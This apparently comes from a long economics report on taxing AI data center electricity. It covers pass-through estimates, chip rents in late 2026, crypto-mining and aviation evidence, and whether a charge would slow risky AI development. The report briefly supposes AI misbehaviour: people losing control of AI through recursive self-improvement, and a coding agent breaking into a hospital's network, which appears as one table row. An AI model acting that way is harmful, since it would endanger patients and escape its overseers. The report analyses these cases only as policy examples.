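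Theory predicts this, but the design of the tax explains part of it. A tax of €8 adds 20 percent to a €40 ticket and 2 percent to a €400 ticket. A student who would pay at most €45 for the €40 flight stays home, while a consultant whose client would pay €500 for the €400 seat still travels. The tax prevents the trip with the smaller surplus, which is also the poorer person's. Few people would call that trip less valuable if the student was going to see a sick parent.

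Business travelers' lower sensitivity to price is also weak evidence that their trips matter more. Their employers usually pay, much as firms pay for the AI tools their staff use. T&E's *Aviation taxes, charges and fees have limited impact on passenger numbers* reports that business travel by the world's biggest companies fell 34 percent between 2019 and 2023, while leisure travel grew. Video calls are a likely reason. Many of the trips that companies had kept buying when fares rose may have had little value, but nobody had a convenient alternative or a strong reason to look for one.

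The studies therefore support a narrow version of the claim that charges shift use toward more valuable applications. When a charge rises, people who were already close to not buying stop first. In air travel, these tend to be leisure travelers on cheap tickets. None of the researchers measured the benefit of a trip to anyone other than the traveler.

A charge on data center electricity would also differ from a ticket tax because it would raise the cost of each AI task roughly in proportion to the power the task uses. Cheap and expensive tasks on similar equipment would both cost about 8 percent more. A fixed tax per token is closer to a ticket tax, since it raises the price of small models by the largest percentage. It might well have the same effect as at European airports, where the cheapest services lost the most customers.

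### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies pay people to check transactions by awarding new coins to whoever's computer solves a puzzle first. Miners improve their chances by running more computers, so mining uses enormous amounts of electricity, which is its main cost. Muller counts only 121 mining sites among about 2,800 US data centers, but they use 20 percent of the power and cause a quarter of the pollution damage from all these data centers. That works out to roughly $120 of damage per MWh for mining and $90 for all other data centers.

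The cost-share rule predicts a strong response, and Bitcoin's reward system makes it stronger. The total prize does not depend on how much electricity miners use, because the software makes the puzzles easier when computers drop out. As a rough illustration, suppose the prizes are worth $10 billion a year and competition leads miners to spend 70 percent of that on electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would use 140 terawatt-hours (TWh). If every miner in the world paid an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and still spent 70 percent of the prizes on electricity, they would use 47 TWh.

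Bitcoin would still issue the same number of coins and process about as many transactions. Having fewer computers would make the network somewhat cheaper to attack, but little else of value would be lost with the 93 TWh, so mining is an unusually good candidate for a charge. It is a poor guide to AI because when AI companies use less computing without becoming more efficient, users get fewer or worse answers, or wait longer for new models.

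In 2023 the Biden administration proposed an excise tax on cryptocurrency miners that would have risen to 30 percent of their electricity costs. Congress did not pass it, so there is no record of how miners would have responded. The table compares the tax's effect on a hypothetical mine and a hypothetical AI data center that each earn $100 and spend $90, assuming neither can raise its prices.

| | Cryptocurrency mine | AI data center |
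|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Electricity | $63.00 | $6.30 |
| Other costs | $27.00 | $83.70 |
| Profit before the tax | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Tax at 30% of electricity cost | $18.90 | $1.89 |
| Profit after the tax | −$8.90 | $8.11 |

The mine would keep running at first, because its owner has already bought the computers and each $100 of revenue still more than covers the $81.90 of electricity and tax. But the owner would have no reason to replace the computers when they wore out, and older machines that earn less per kilowatt-hour would stop sooner. The AI data center would keep running even under a $101 charge, which would bring its bill for power and pollution to about $14 of every $100 in revenue. A charge on power would affect the construction of new AI data centers long before it led owners to switch off existing chips.

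The proposed tax would have matched the damage poorly. At a power price of 5 cents per kWh, it would have been $15 per MWh, about an eighth of the damage implied by Muller's figures. Because it was based on the price of electricity rather than on pollution, a miner buying wind power at 6 cents would have owed more per kWh than one buying coal power at 4 cents.

### What miners do to local prices

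Miners also affect the electricity bills of people who live near them. Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) studied this in *When cryptomining comes to town*, using upstate New York, where cold weather and cheap hydropower attracted miners early. A high Bitcoin price makes mining more profitable and so raises miners' demand for power, but it has no obvious direct effect on a bakery's demand. They could therefore use changes in the Bitcoin price to isolate the effect of mining on local electricity prices.

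Mining cost the average household an estimated extra $88 a year and the average small business $168, or $296 million in total. Extra local tax revenue offset only about 14 percent of this. The price elasticities of demand were 0.07 for households and 0.17 for small businesses, so most customers paid the higher price and hardly reduced their use. Much of the extra money went to power producers, so it was largely a transfer, like the higher capacity prices in PJM.

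The harm can be more serious where prices cannot rise. Chinese provinces set fixed electricity prices, so a city with too little power has to ration it. Benetton and colleagues found that after miners moved into inland Chinese cities, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, compared with cities without mining. These effects are very large, and cities that attracted miners may have differed in other ways, but other businesses losing access to power would explain the direction of the effects.

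The economists also cite the case of Nammo, an ammunition maker in Norway. In 2023 it complained that it could not expand because a TikTok data center was using the available power, and its chief executive blamed "the storage of cat videos." The local utility supplied customers in the order they came, regardless of private or social value. An electricity charge on data centers alone would do little for Nammo unless it led the data center to use less power. A higher price for the scarce connection would be a more direct remedy.

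### Moving to avoid a charge

Cryptocurrency mining is the clearest example of an industry moving when the rules change, although the most quoted figures exaggerate how much of it moved. Benetton and colleagues report that the United States had about 8 percent of the world's mining in 2020 and more than 30 percent from July 2021, after China banned it. China had hosted at least 65 percent. If all of that had stopped and no machines had moved, the US share would still have risen to 23 percent, because the world total was smaller. Only the rest of the increase needs another explanation, such as miners shipping their computers to America or American miners expanding.

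The economists expect a local ban in New York would likely shift the problem to places without one. A tax in one country would have a similar effect, since miners elsewhere would take the prizes that the taxed miners gave up and buy more computers. The 30 percent excise might have driven mining out of the United States without reducing it much worldwide.

AI companies have less to gain from moving, since avoiding the $101 charge would save only about 8 percent of a data center's yearly cost. A finished data center that sat idle for a month would lose about as much in sales, even if it sold its computing at cost. A site abroad that opened a month late would therefore need about a year to make up the loss, though the saving would continue every year after that. It would also need chips, a grid connection and permission to handle customers' data.

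Cheap power seems to attract data centers within the United States. Muller notes that electricity in Texas and Virginia costs businesses about 30 percent less than the national average, and that these two states have the most data center pollution. Fiber-optic cables, land and tax breaks may also help explain the pattern.

Training a model is the AI work most like cryptocurrency mining, because it does not need to happen near anyone. Answering customers' requests is still more mobile than air travel, because a developer can switch to a foreign host without going anywhere. Few Swedes live close enough to Copenhagen to fly from there to avoid a $7 tax, and Stråle found no sign that they did, but also cites evidence of Germans using airports across the border.

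## Studies of who bears taxes on energy and digital services

The estimate that a pollution charge would cut metered AI use by 4 to 8 percent assumed that buyers would pay the whole charge. Swedish air travelers paid nearly all of the ticket tax, but an airline can move a plane to a more profitable route. A company that has filled a building with AI chips can do little with them except sell computing, so it might accept a lower profit to keep them busy. Economists have a formula for how a charge is split between buyers and sellers, and have studied the split in power markets, factories and online platforms.

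### The pass-through formula

The price elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage increase in the amount sellers offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. The price elasticity of demand, *D*, is written here without its minus sign. Suppose a government imposes a charge worth *t* percent of the price, and buyers end up paying a share *ρ* of it.

Buyers then pay *ρt* percent more, so they cut their use by *D* × *ρt* percent. Sellers keep (1 − *ρ*)*t* percent less, so they cut the amount they offer by *S* × (1 − *ρ*)*t* percent. Every unit sold is also a unit bought, so the two cuts must be equal:

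*D* × *ρ* = *S* × (1 − *ρ*)

Solving for the pass-through gives

*ρ* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

The formula assumes a small charge and many competing sellers. Whichever side responds less to the price bears more of the charge.

Suppose the demand elasticity is 1, the top of the likely range for AI in the first year. When chips are scarce, a higher price brings few extra chips into use, so *S* might be 0.2. Buyers then pay 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 percent, of the charge. When companies can easily build more data centers or postpone them, *S* might be 5, and buyers pay 5 / 6, or about 83 percent. These values of *S* are illustrative because nobody has measured the actual supply elasticity. The table applies them to a charge worth 8.4 percent of the price.

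| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share buyers pay | Price rise for buyers | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 17% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 91% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

While chips are sold out, the charge would mostly reduce the profits of the companies that own chips and data centers. It would cost about $716,000 a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. In the 17 percent case, customers would pay about $119,000 of that and the owners about $597,000. The government would still collect nearly all the money it expected, so the charge could raise revenue well while barely changing how people use AI.

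### Chip rents in late 2026

For most of 2026, the scarce case fit better, since chip rents kept rising while tokens got cheaper, but rents began to fall in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article on SpaceX's chip rentals, that SpaceX cut the hourly rent per chip for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53.

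Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips also fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites The Information. The report attributes the drop to new US export rules, which left more chips on the American market, and to higher borrowing costs and construction delays, which weakened demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply." *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also from The Information, cites brokers who say some AI startups are quietly trying to offload rented servers.

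The shortage still isn't over. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut but said rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Parekh also notes that rents for the B200, one of the Blackwell chips, had risen 48 percent since late August.

Rents also remain far above costs. Suppose a Blackwell chip draws 2 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking. At the $1.20 per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, running it would cost about $2.40 an hour, and the pollution charge would add 20 cents. SpaceX's reduced rent is four to five times the $2.40. Its real costs may be higher than the model's, and the rent must also cover gaps between tenants, but these probably don't explain the whole difference. The charge would be about 2 percent of the rent, so the 8.4 percent in the table overstates its share. At 17 percent pass-through, the rent would rise by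 about 0.3 percent.

Rents this high also leave little wasteful use for the charge to correct. A customer who pays $10 an hour for a chip already skips any job worth less than that. The full cost of the hour, including pollution, is about $2.60, so the remaining jobs are all worth more than their full cost. Wasteful use could survive on free and flat-rate plans, but if the chips' owners absorbed the charge, it would not affect those users either.

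Falling rents would not bring about the 83 percent case immediately. At 2 kilowatts, power and the charge together would cost about 37 cents an hour, so owners would keep their chips running even at a rent of $5 an hour. The supply of computing can respond only when companies order fewer new chips, which they will do once they no longer expect an adequate return from a new data center. 财联社 warns that cloud companies may cut their orders if rents keep falling.

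That adjustment could happen quickly because the industry is growing fast. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If the number of chips in use grew by 40 percent a year, skipping about two months of purchases could leave companies with 7 percent fewer chips than planned. The adjustment might take only a year or two, depending on how far ahead they have ordered.

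### Carbon permits and Spanish power plants

The closest studies of pass-through concern energy costs. In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014), Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant used fuel data to estimate what it cost Spanish power plants to produce one more megawatt-hour, and measured how much of the price of European carbon permits ended up in the wholesale price of electricity. The wholesale price rose by about 80 percent of the plants' emissions costs, even though the plants had received permits free, according to *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university, UC3M.

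Free permits didn't keep electricity prices down, because plants could sell any permits they didn't use. Suppose a gas plant emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a permit for one ton costs €20. Generating one more megawatt-hour uses up €8 worth of permits. If the electricity price rises by 80 percent of that, a plant with free permits earns an extra €6.40 per megawatt-hour.

The pass-through formula helps explain why buyers bore such a high share of the cost. Deryugina and colleagues found a demand elasticity of 0.09 for Illinois households in the first six months after a price change. At that figure, even a supply elasticity of 0.5 would put 85 percent of the cost on buyers. AI customers respond much more to price, so the Spanish result is better evidence about the power data centers buy than about the computing they sell. If a government charged power plants for carbon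 instead of taxing data centers, most of the cost would probably reach the data centers' electricity bills.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also proposes free allowances, in this case for large AI companies. If the number of allowances were fixed, a company could raise its prices and keep the extra revenue, as the Spanish plants did. The proposal instead ties allowances to computing output, so a company that used more power to do more computing would receive more allowances. That would lower the cost of the additional power and shrink both the price rise and the windfall.

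### Energy costs in American factories

Factories passed on somewhat less. In *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020) studied six industries with simple products: boxes, bread, cement, concrete, gasoline and plywood. They used census records of each plant's output, prices, labor, equipment and energy, collected every five years from 1972 to 1997. From these they estimated each plant's markup, and then its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit).

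Costs and prices can move together for many reasons, so the study used only cost changes caused by fuel prices. When coal became more expensive nationally, for example, electricity prices rose most in states that burned a lot of it, regardless of how well a local bakery was run. The study also compared industries that relied on different fuels. On average, when energy prices raised marginal cost by $1, the product's price rose by about 70 cents.

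That doesn't mean that buyers bore 70 percent of the burden, because owners can also lose sales. Let *m* be 0 when many firms compete and 1 when a single firm controls the market. In the model that Ganapati and colleagues use,

buyers' loss / owners' loss = *ρ* / (1 − (1 − *m*)*ρ*)

Under full competition, if a $1 cost increase raises the price by 70 cents, sellers lose 30 cents per unit and buyers bear 70 percent of the total loss. A monopolist loses the whole dollar, because it had already set its most profitable price and the gain from a slightly higher one is about offset by lost sales. Buyers then bear 70 / 170, or 41 percent, of the total loss. Halfway between, with *m* at 0.5, they bear 52 percent. For the six industries, Ganapati and colleagues estimate that consumers bear between 25 and 75 percent of the burden.

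The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobbying group, argued that under US climate legislation, factories couldn't raise prices quickly enough to cover their energy costs. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that companies would pass the costs on to consumers. Manufacturers passed on 70 cents of each added dollar of energy costs, so both were partly right.

Market power also affects how much the price rises. A monopolist with constant costs and a straight demand curve passes on half of a cost increase. If its customers' price elasticity is instead 2 at every price, it charges twice its cost, so a $1 cost increase raises the price by $2. Large markups in AI would therefore not guarantee that companies absorb the charge. For a given price rise, larger markups increase the owners' loss, but the size of the rise depends on how demand changes at higher prices.

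Ganapati and colleagues warn against applying their exact estimates to current policy because they studied fuel prices rather than taxes, and only over the short to medium run. The products they studied, such as bread and plywood, also have fairly stable prices, while the cost of a given level of AI performance falls several-fold a year. Still, 70 percent is a reasonable guide to how much of an increase in energy costs competing firms pass on to customers when they have spare capacity.

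### Digital taxes that Google, Amazon and Apple added to their fees

Several countries have taxed the revenue of large technology companies, and Amazon, Google and Apple publicly raised fees or prices in response. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Amazon raised its fees for independent sellers in the United Kingdom by 2 percent on September 1, 2020, the same rate as the country's new digital services tax. Google added 2 percent to the cost of ads in the UK and 5 percent in Austria and Turkey. Apple changed how it pays developers in the UK and raised App Store prices in Turkey by 7.5 percent.

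An extra line on an invoice is weak evidence that the customer bears the tax. Google sells much of its ad space by auction. An advertiser willing to pay $100 for a placement might bid $98 once a 2 percent fee is added, so Google would collect about the same total as before and still owe the tax. Ad space beside popular searches is limited, so this resembles the case of scarce chips.

Better evidence comes from Amazon. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers. An earlier version of the paper (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) found that Amazon recovered only about half of the tax on average, which is a reason to be cautious about the newer estimate.

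Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied how much of a fee increase Amazon's sellers pass on to their customers. Amazon had twice raised its fees for some products but not others, and Tsai compared the two groups' prices before and after. About 45 percent of the fee increase reached consumers. If Amazon raised a $15 fee on a $100 item by 2 percent, or 30 cents, the customer would pay about 13 cents more and the seller would absorb the other 17. The split also depended on the product's popularity and the number of competing sellers.

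An economic assessment cited by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, predicted that consumers would bear about 55 percent of France's digital services tax, online vendors 40 percent and the digital companies only 5 percent.

There is a good theoretical argument that the companies should have borne more of the tax. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* points out that a platform may earn its revenue at little marginal cost. If an app costs nothing to copy, the price that brings in the most revenue before a 2 percent tax also brings in the most after it, so the developer has no reason to change the price. If each copy costs $4, the tax affects pricing as if that cost had risen to about $4.08, and the price goes up. Amazon's fee increases suggest that real companies don't follow the zero-cost version of the theory closely, perhaps because a new tax gave them an occasion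 to raise fees they had kept low.

Computing is a substantial marginal cost for AI companies, and a charge on electricity would raise it. Based on this factor alone, they are more likely than Amazon to pass a charge on to customers.

### Leases and long contracts

Even a company that could pass the charge on may have to wait for its contracts to expire. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on terms that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh, so those rents could change within a few months. The startup Featherless AI recently leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average rent. Unless that contract covers new taxes, the chips' owner would have to absorb the charge until the lease ends.

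If all chip leases lasted four years and a quarter of them expired each year, a charge that raised new rents by 7 percent would raise the average rent by less than 2 percent after one year. API token prices are easier to change because companies post them and can revise them overnight.

Who bears Virginia's electricity tax depends heavily on contract terms. The law makes whoever pays the utility account liable for the tax, according to Williams Mullen. A technology company that leases a whole building and has its own utility account pays the tax directly. If the landlord holds the account, the landlord owes the tax and can recover it from tenants only if the lease allows. Landlords often bill tenants for metered power at cost, but a lease signed before 2026 may not make clear whether that cost includes a tax on consumption. At $78,000 per megawatt, the tax on a tenant's 10 megawatts of equipment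 would be $780,000 a year.

Another dispute concerns refunds of tax revenue above the state's yearly limit, which the state credits, without interest, to the account that paid. A tenant that reimbursed its landlord for the tax might never receive the credit unless the lease requires the landlord to pass it on. Leases are private, so there is no public record of how Virginia's landlords and tenants have divided the tax.

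### Competition from places without the charge

A digital services tax depends on where the customers are, so Amazon can't avoid the British tax on British sales by moving its servers to Ireland. But a tax on a data center's electricity applies only where the data center is, and Faivre and Cen warn that it may lead companies to look for the jurisdiction with the lowest rate or move their computing offshore.

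Customers' ability to buy computing elsewhere limits pass-through even if none of them switch. Suppose Virginia alone imposes a charge, and customers can get equivalent computing from Ohio or Texas. The demand elasticity might then be 10 for Virginia's computing, even if it is only 1 for all computing. Virginia's data centers could pass on 2 percent of the charge if their supply elasticity were 0.2, and a third if it were 5.

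Data center owners can't move a finished building, so those with sites in Virginia would bear most of the charge at first. Later, companies would build elsewhere until Virginia's data centers earned the same return as others, and the loss would fall on the owners of whatever can't leave the state, such as land next to substations and fiber-optic cables. Customers who need computers close to Washington or New York for speed would pay more of the charge.

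Foreign data centers would limit a national charge in the same way, but less, because moving abroad is harder. A government could also charge for AI services sold to its residents wherever the computing happened, as with digital services taxes. It would then need to know how dirty the electricity used abroad was, which a foreign company might have no reason to report.

### Who would pay, and over what period

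In the first year or so, a national charge would fall mostly on shareholders of companies that own chips and data centers, and on any tenants whose leases pass on power costs. These shareholders tend to be wealthier than the public, so the charge would fall more lightly on people with little money than its supporters or critics might expect. Prices for API developers would probably rise slightly or not at all.

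Chipmakers could also bear part of the charge, because a data center company that earns less per chip will offer less for new ones. Computing equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the yearly cost of the AI campus that Van Nieuwerburgh described, so an 11 percent cut in the price of that equipment would offset the whole charge. According to 财联社, the bank Mizuho forecasts that a 4 to 13 percent fall in Nvidia's prices would reduce its earnings per share by 6 to 18 percent in fiscal 2029. Nvidia sells worldwide and would not cut prices that far over a tax in one country, but its large profit margins would let it absorb part of the charge.

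Over the following two to four years, as leases expired and companies adjusted their orders, more of the charge would reach the buyers of computing. Token prices might reflect little of it, since they don't closely follow chip rents. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent from late August while B200 rents rose.

Businesses that buy AI services would then pass some of the charge on to their own customers. If AI companies' customers paid 83 percent of the charge, and those customers were all businesses that passed on 70 percent of their share, as the factories did, consumers would bear 58 percent. If the charge equaled the $8 billion of pollution damage from AI in 2025, consumers would pay about $13 a year per US resident, or somewhat less because many customers live abroad.

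## Whether the same charge would reduce risks from AI

Besides pollution, Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies leave to outsiders. This is the risk of large-scale, irreversible damage, such as from people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to make a biological weapon. Companies keep the profits from building frontier models, the most capable ones, while everyone shares the danger. A charge on data center power might reduce that danger as a side benefit, because it would also make training and research more expensive.

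### How far a charge would set computing back

With an elasticity of 1 and full pass-through, the 8.4 percent price rise would cut computing by 7.7 percent. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth at that pace would make up the loss in

365 × ln(1.084) / ln(2.5) ≈ 32 days.

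Chips sold in one quarter are only part of the stock, but the whole stock is growing about as fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which gives 31 days.

As long as growth continued at the same pace, the charge would keep the industry's computing about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. If growth slowed, the delay would lengthen, reaching 73 days at growth of 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and that the evidence of a further slowdown since then is not statistically significant.

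A one-month delay is also close to the most that a charge of this size could achieve at the current pace. While chips are scarce, their owners would absorb most of the cost, and if use fell by only 1.4 percent, growth would make that up in less than a week. Progress also depends on better methods as well as computing. If those methods triple what a company can do with each unit of computing every year, regardless of the charge, the one-month delay shrinks to about 15 days. In practice it would be a little longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

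In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which is how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

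The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will matter much less. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and considers this a slight underestimate. Anthropic has continued its research in the meantime, so it can start the postponed run with better methods than it had in November.

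Those 2 to 3 days are not a forecast of a charge's effect, because a charge would affect every company in the country, make experiments as well as large training runs more expensive, and last longer than six weeks. But the comparison shows that progress can slow only slightly when a company delays one input and keeps the others going.

A charge large enough to set computing back by a year would have to cut it 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1, that means raising the cost of computing by 150 percent, or about $1.80 for each kilowatt-hour. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would take about $6.30. These estimates apply the elasticities to price changes far larger than those used to measure them, and they ignore operators' efforts to save power. Still, they suggest that a charge meant to slow AI would have to be far higher than one meant to cover pollution damage. At $1.80, a chatbot that helps with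 homework would be taxed at 18 times the damage its electricity causes.

### Research spending and a higher price

A small cut in total computing could still reduce risk if most of the cut came from the most dangerous work. The evidence suggests that frontier research would be cut less than other uses, because it is probably among the least sensitive to price. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, valued at list prices. An 8.4 percent price rise would add about $200 a day.

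That is a real expense, roughly $50,000 over a working year, but it is small compared with the recent growth in researchers' use. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures that growth at the prices OpenAI charges developers. At that pace, an 8.4 percent rise equals less than four days of growth. OpenAI's cost is lower than the list price because it runs its own models.

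The charge also looks small compared with the growth in the companies' total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. If the whole charge were passed on to Anthropic, it would add up to $840 million a quarter, and the company's spending grows by that much in about three weeks.

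In an example with invented elasticities, an AI company divides its computing equally between research, which has an elasticity of 0.2, and paying customers, whose use has an elasticity of 1. An 8.4 percent price rise reduces computing for research by 1.6 percent and for customers by 7.7 percent, so research goes from 50 percent of the total to 51.6 percent. The company uses less computing overall, but a slightly larger share of it goes into building the next model.

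Whether that shift makes AI more dangerous depends on what the researchers do. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors and people lose track of what is changing. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, gives the hope of solving alignment as one reason to automate research, since an automated researcher could also work on safety. A charge based only on electricity use would be the same for safety research as for research on building more powerful models.

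### Casual chat, scams and safety tests

Harmless casual use would mostly go uncharged because it happens on free plans. If providers tightened the limits on those plans, more chips might be left for research.

The charge would do little to deter scams. A scam message about as long as a short chat answer would carry a charge of 0.003 cents, so $500 from one victim would cover the charge on more than 14 million messages. Faivre and Cen point out that recent frontier models have lowered the effort, cost and skill that a cyberattack requires. The charge would raise only the cost. An attacker who spent $10,000 on AI to steal $1 million would pay another $840, and one who wanted to hurt people rather than make money would have even less reason to stop.

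Among these uses, the charge might most affect safety testing by outsiders. A university group with a $200,000 grant for computing can't raise its budget when prices rise, so it would run about 7.7 percent fewer tests. The company whose model it is testing can spend more because it expects revenue from that model. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing safety tests use or how testers respond to prices, so this is an inference from how fixed budgets work. It also applies to a developer's own safety team if managers give it a fixed allowance.

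A fixed credit like the one described earlier for schools could protect safety testers from the charge, but AI companies would have an incentive to push for a broad definition of safety testing that covers their other work.

### Efficiency and relocation

A pollution charge would raise the price of electricity far more than the cost of computing, so it would give operators a strong new reason to save power on each chip, through better cooling and newer equipment, and a much weaker one to invent methods that need fewer chips. This matters for safety because a training method that needs a tenth of the chips might let many more companies, including careless ones, build a dangerous model, whereas efficient cooling does not help anyone build one.

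The charge would add little to the existing push toward such methods. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing provided almost 80 percent more of that capacity, even without a charge.

Relocation could do more damage to safety than to the environment. If a project moves from Virginia to a country with equally dirty power, carbon emissions stay the same. But the American government may lose the ability to inspect the site, question its staff or require security for the model. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the technology policy think tank ITIF gives the same warning as Albrecht about AI work moving abroad. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo does too, in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

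At 8.4 percent, companies have only a modest incentive to leave, because opening a site a month late would cancel about a year's savings. At $1.80 per kilowatt-hour, leaving would more than halve a company's computing costs, so the warning that companies will leave would be much harder to dismiss.

A charge in one country also slows that country relative to its rivals. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a one-month setback in the United States alone would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Amodei would count this as a loss, because he wants to avoid authoritarian states building advanced AI first. But Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and probably an agreement with China. On that view, neither protecting a lead of a few months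 nor delaying American companies by a few weeks with a charge can make AI safe.

### Money and records for regulators

The charge's most practical contribution to safety may be its revenue. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has asked for $73 million for AI work in 2027. A charge equal to the pollution damage from AI in 2025 would have raised about $8 billion. One percent of that, $80 million, is eight times CAISI's maximum funding for fiscal 2026.

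Revenue from the charge would help fund government oversight of AI. Governments struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and an office that depends on annual appropriations can lose its budget when political priorities change. Faivre and Cen cite tobacco, where fees on manufacturers help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of their products. They also note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Congress could use reconciliation to pass the charge but probably not new safety rules, because Senate rules let members strike provisions that have little to do with the budget.

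Revenue from the charge does not automatically go to regulators. Virginia's electricity tax, for example, helps pay for health insurance. Congress would have to reserve a share for oversight, and the budget of a regulator funded by the tax would grow whenever AI companies used more power. A modest fee on the largest developers would raise $80 million just as well, because the sum is so small.

Tax records might also help regulators know who is computing what. Utilities already meter electricity, and tax agencies already audit companies. If a company trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip drew 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling, the run would use 432,000 MWh. The company would owe about $44 million, a tax bill too large for auditors to miss.

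The meter would show the address and a load of 200 megawatts, but not whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers, or running AI at all. Faivre and Cen consider it much harder to separate AI from other computing than to measure the power, and ask whether a search engine counts when its results later become training data. A tax on chip-hours would produce more useful records than a tax on electricity. A law requiring companies to report large training runs would produce better records than either, without a tax. U.S. tax returns are also confidential, so Congress would have to let the tax agency share them with CAISI.

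Power records could be more valuable between countries that don't trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, and they consider verification essential. A data center that draws 200 megawatts is hard to hide, so power records could help inspectors decide where to look.

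### Why one price cannot serve two aims

Revenue and records would be useful at any tax rate. The problem is the rate, because the pollution from a kilowatt-hour is almost unrelated to the danger of the computing it powers. The table applies Muller's state damage figures to the 90-day training run above and the $101 average to the other uses.

| Use | Electricity | Pollution charge |
|---|---|---|
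| Training run in Iowa | 432,000 MWh | $65.7 million |
| The same run in Oregon | 432,000 MWh | $28.5 million |
| The same run on newly built nuclear power | 432,000 MWh | About $0 |
| A million homework answers | 0.34 MWh | $34 |
| A million scam messages | 0.34 MWh | $34 |
| A coding agent's session that breaks into a hospital's network | 0.0003 MWh | 3.2¢ |

An AI company could avoid the whole charge by building a nuclear plant, which would be good for air quality but would not make its models safer.

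Suppose a government knew the expected harm from frontier research and included it in a single rate for all uses. Suppose also that frontier research uses 10 percent of the electricity and causes $1,000 of expected harm per megawatt-hour on top of $101 of pollution, while all other uses cause only the pollution. If every use responded equally to price, the best single rate would be the average harm, $201 per megawatt-hour. That would overcharge other uses by $100 and undercharge frontier research by $900.

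The best rate falls further when research is less sensitive to price. Peter Diamond, who helped to develop the theorem on input taxes, showed in 1973 that a single corrective rate should give more weight to the uses that respond more. With elasticities of 0.2 for research and 1 for everything else, research gets a weight of only about 2 percent:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022

The best single rate is then about $123, barely above the charge for pollution alone. Raising it further would mostly drive away harmless uses. Charging harmless uses $101 and risky uses $1,101 would set the right rate for each.

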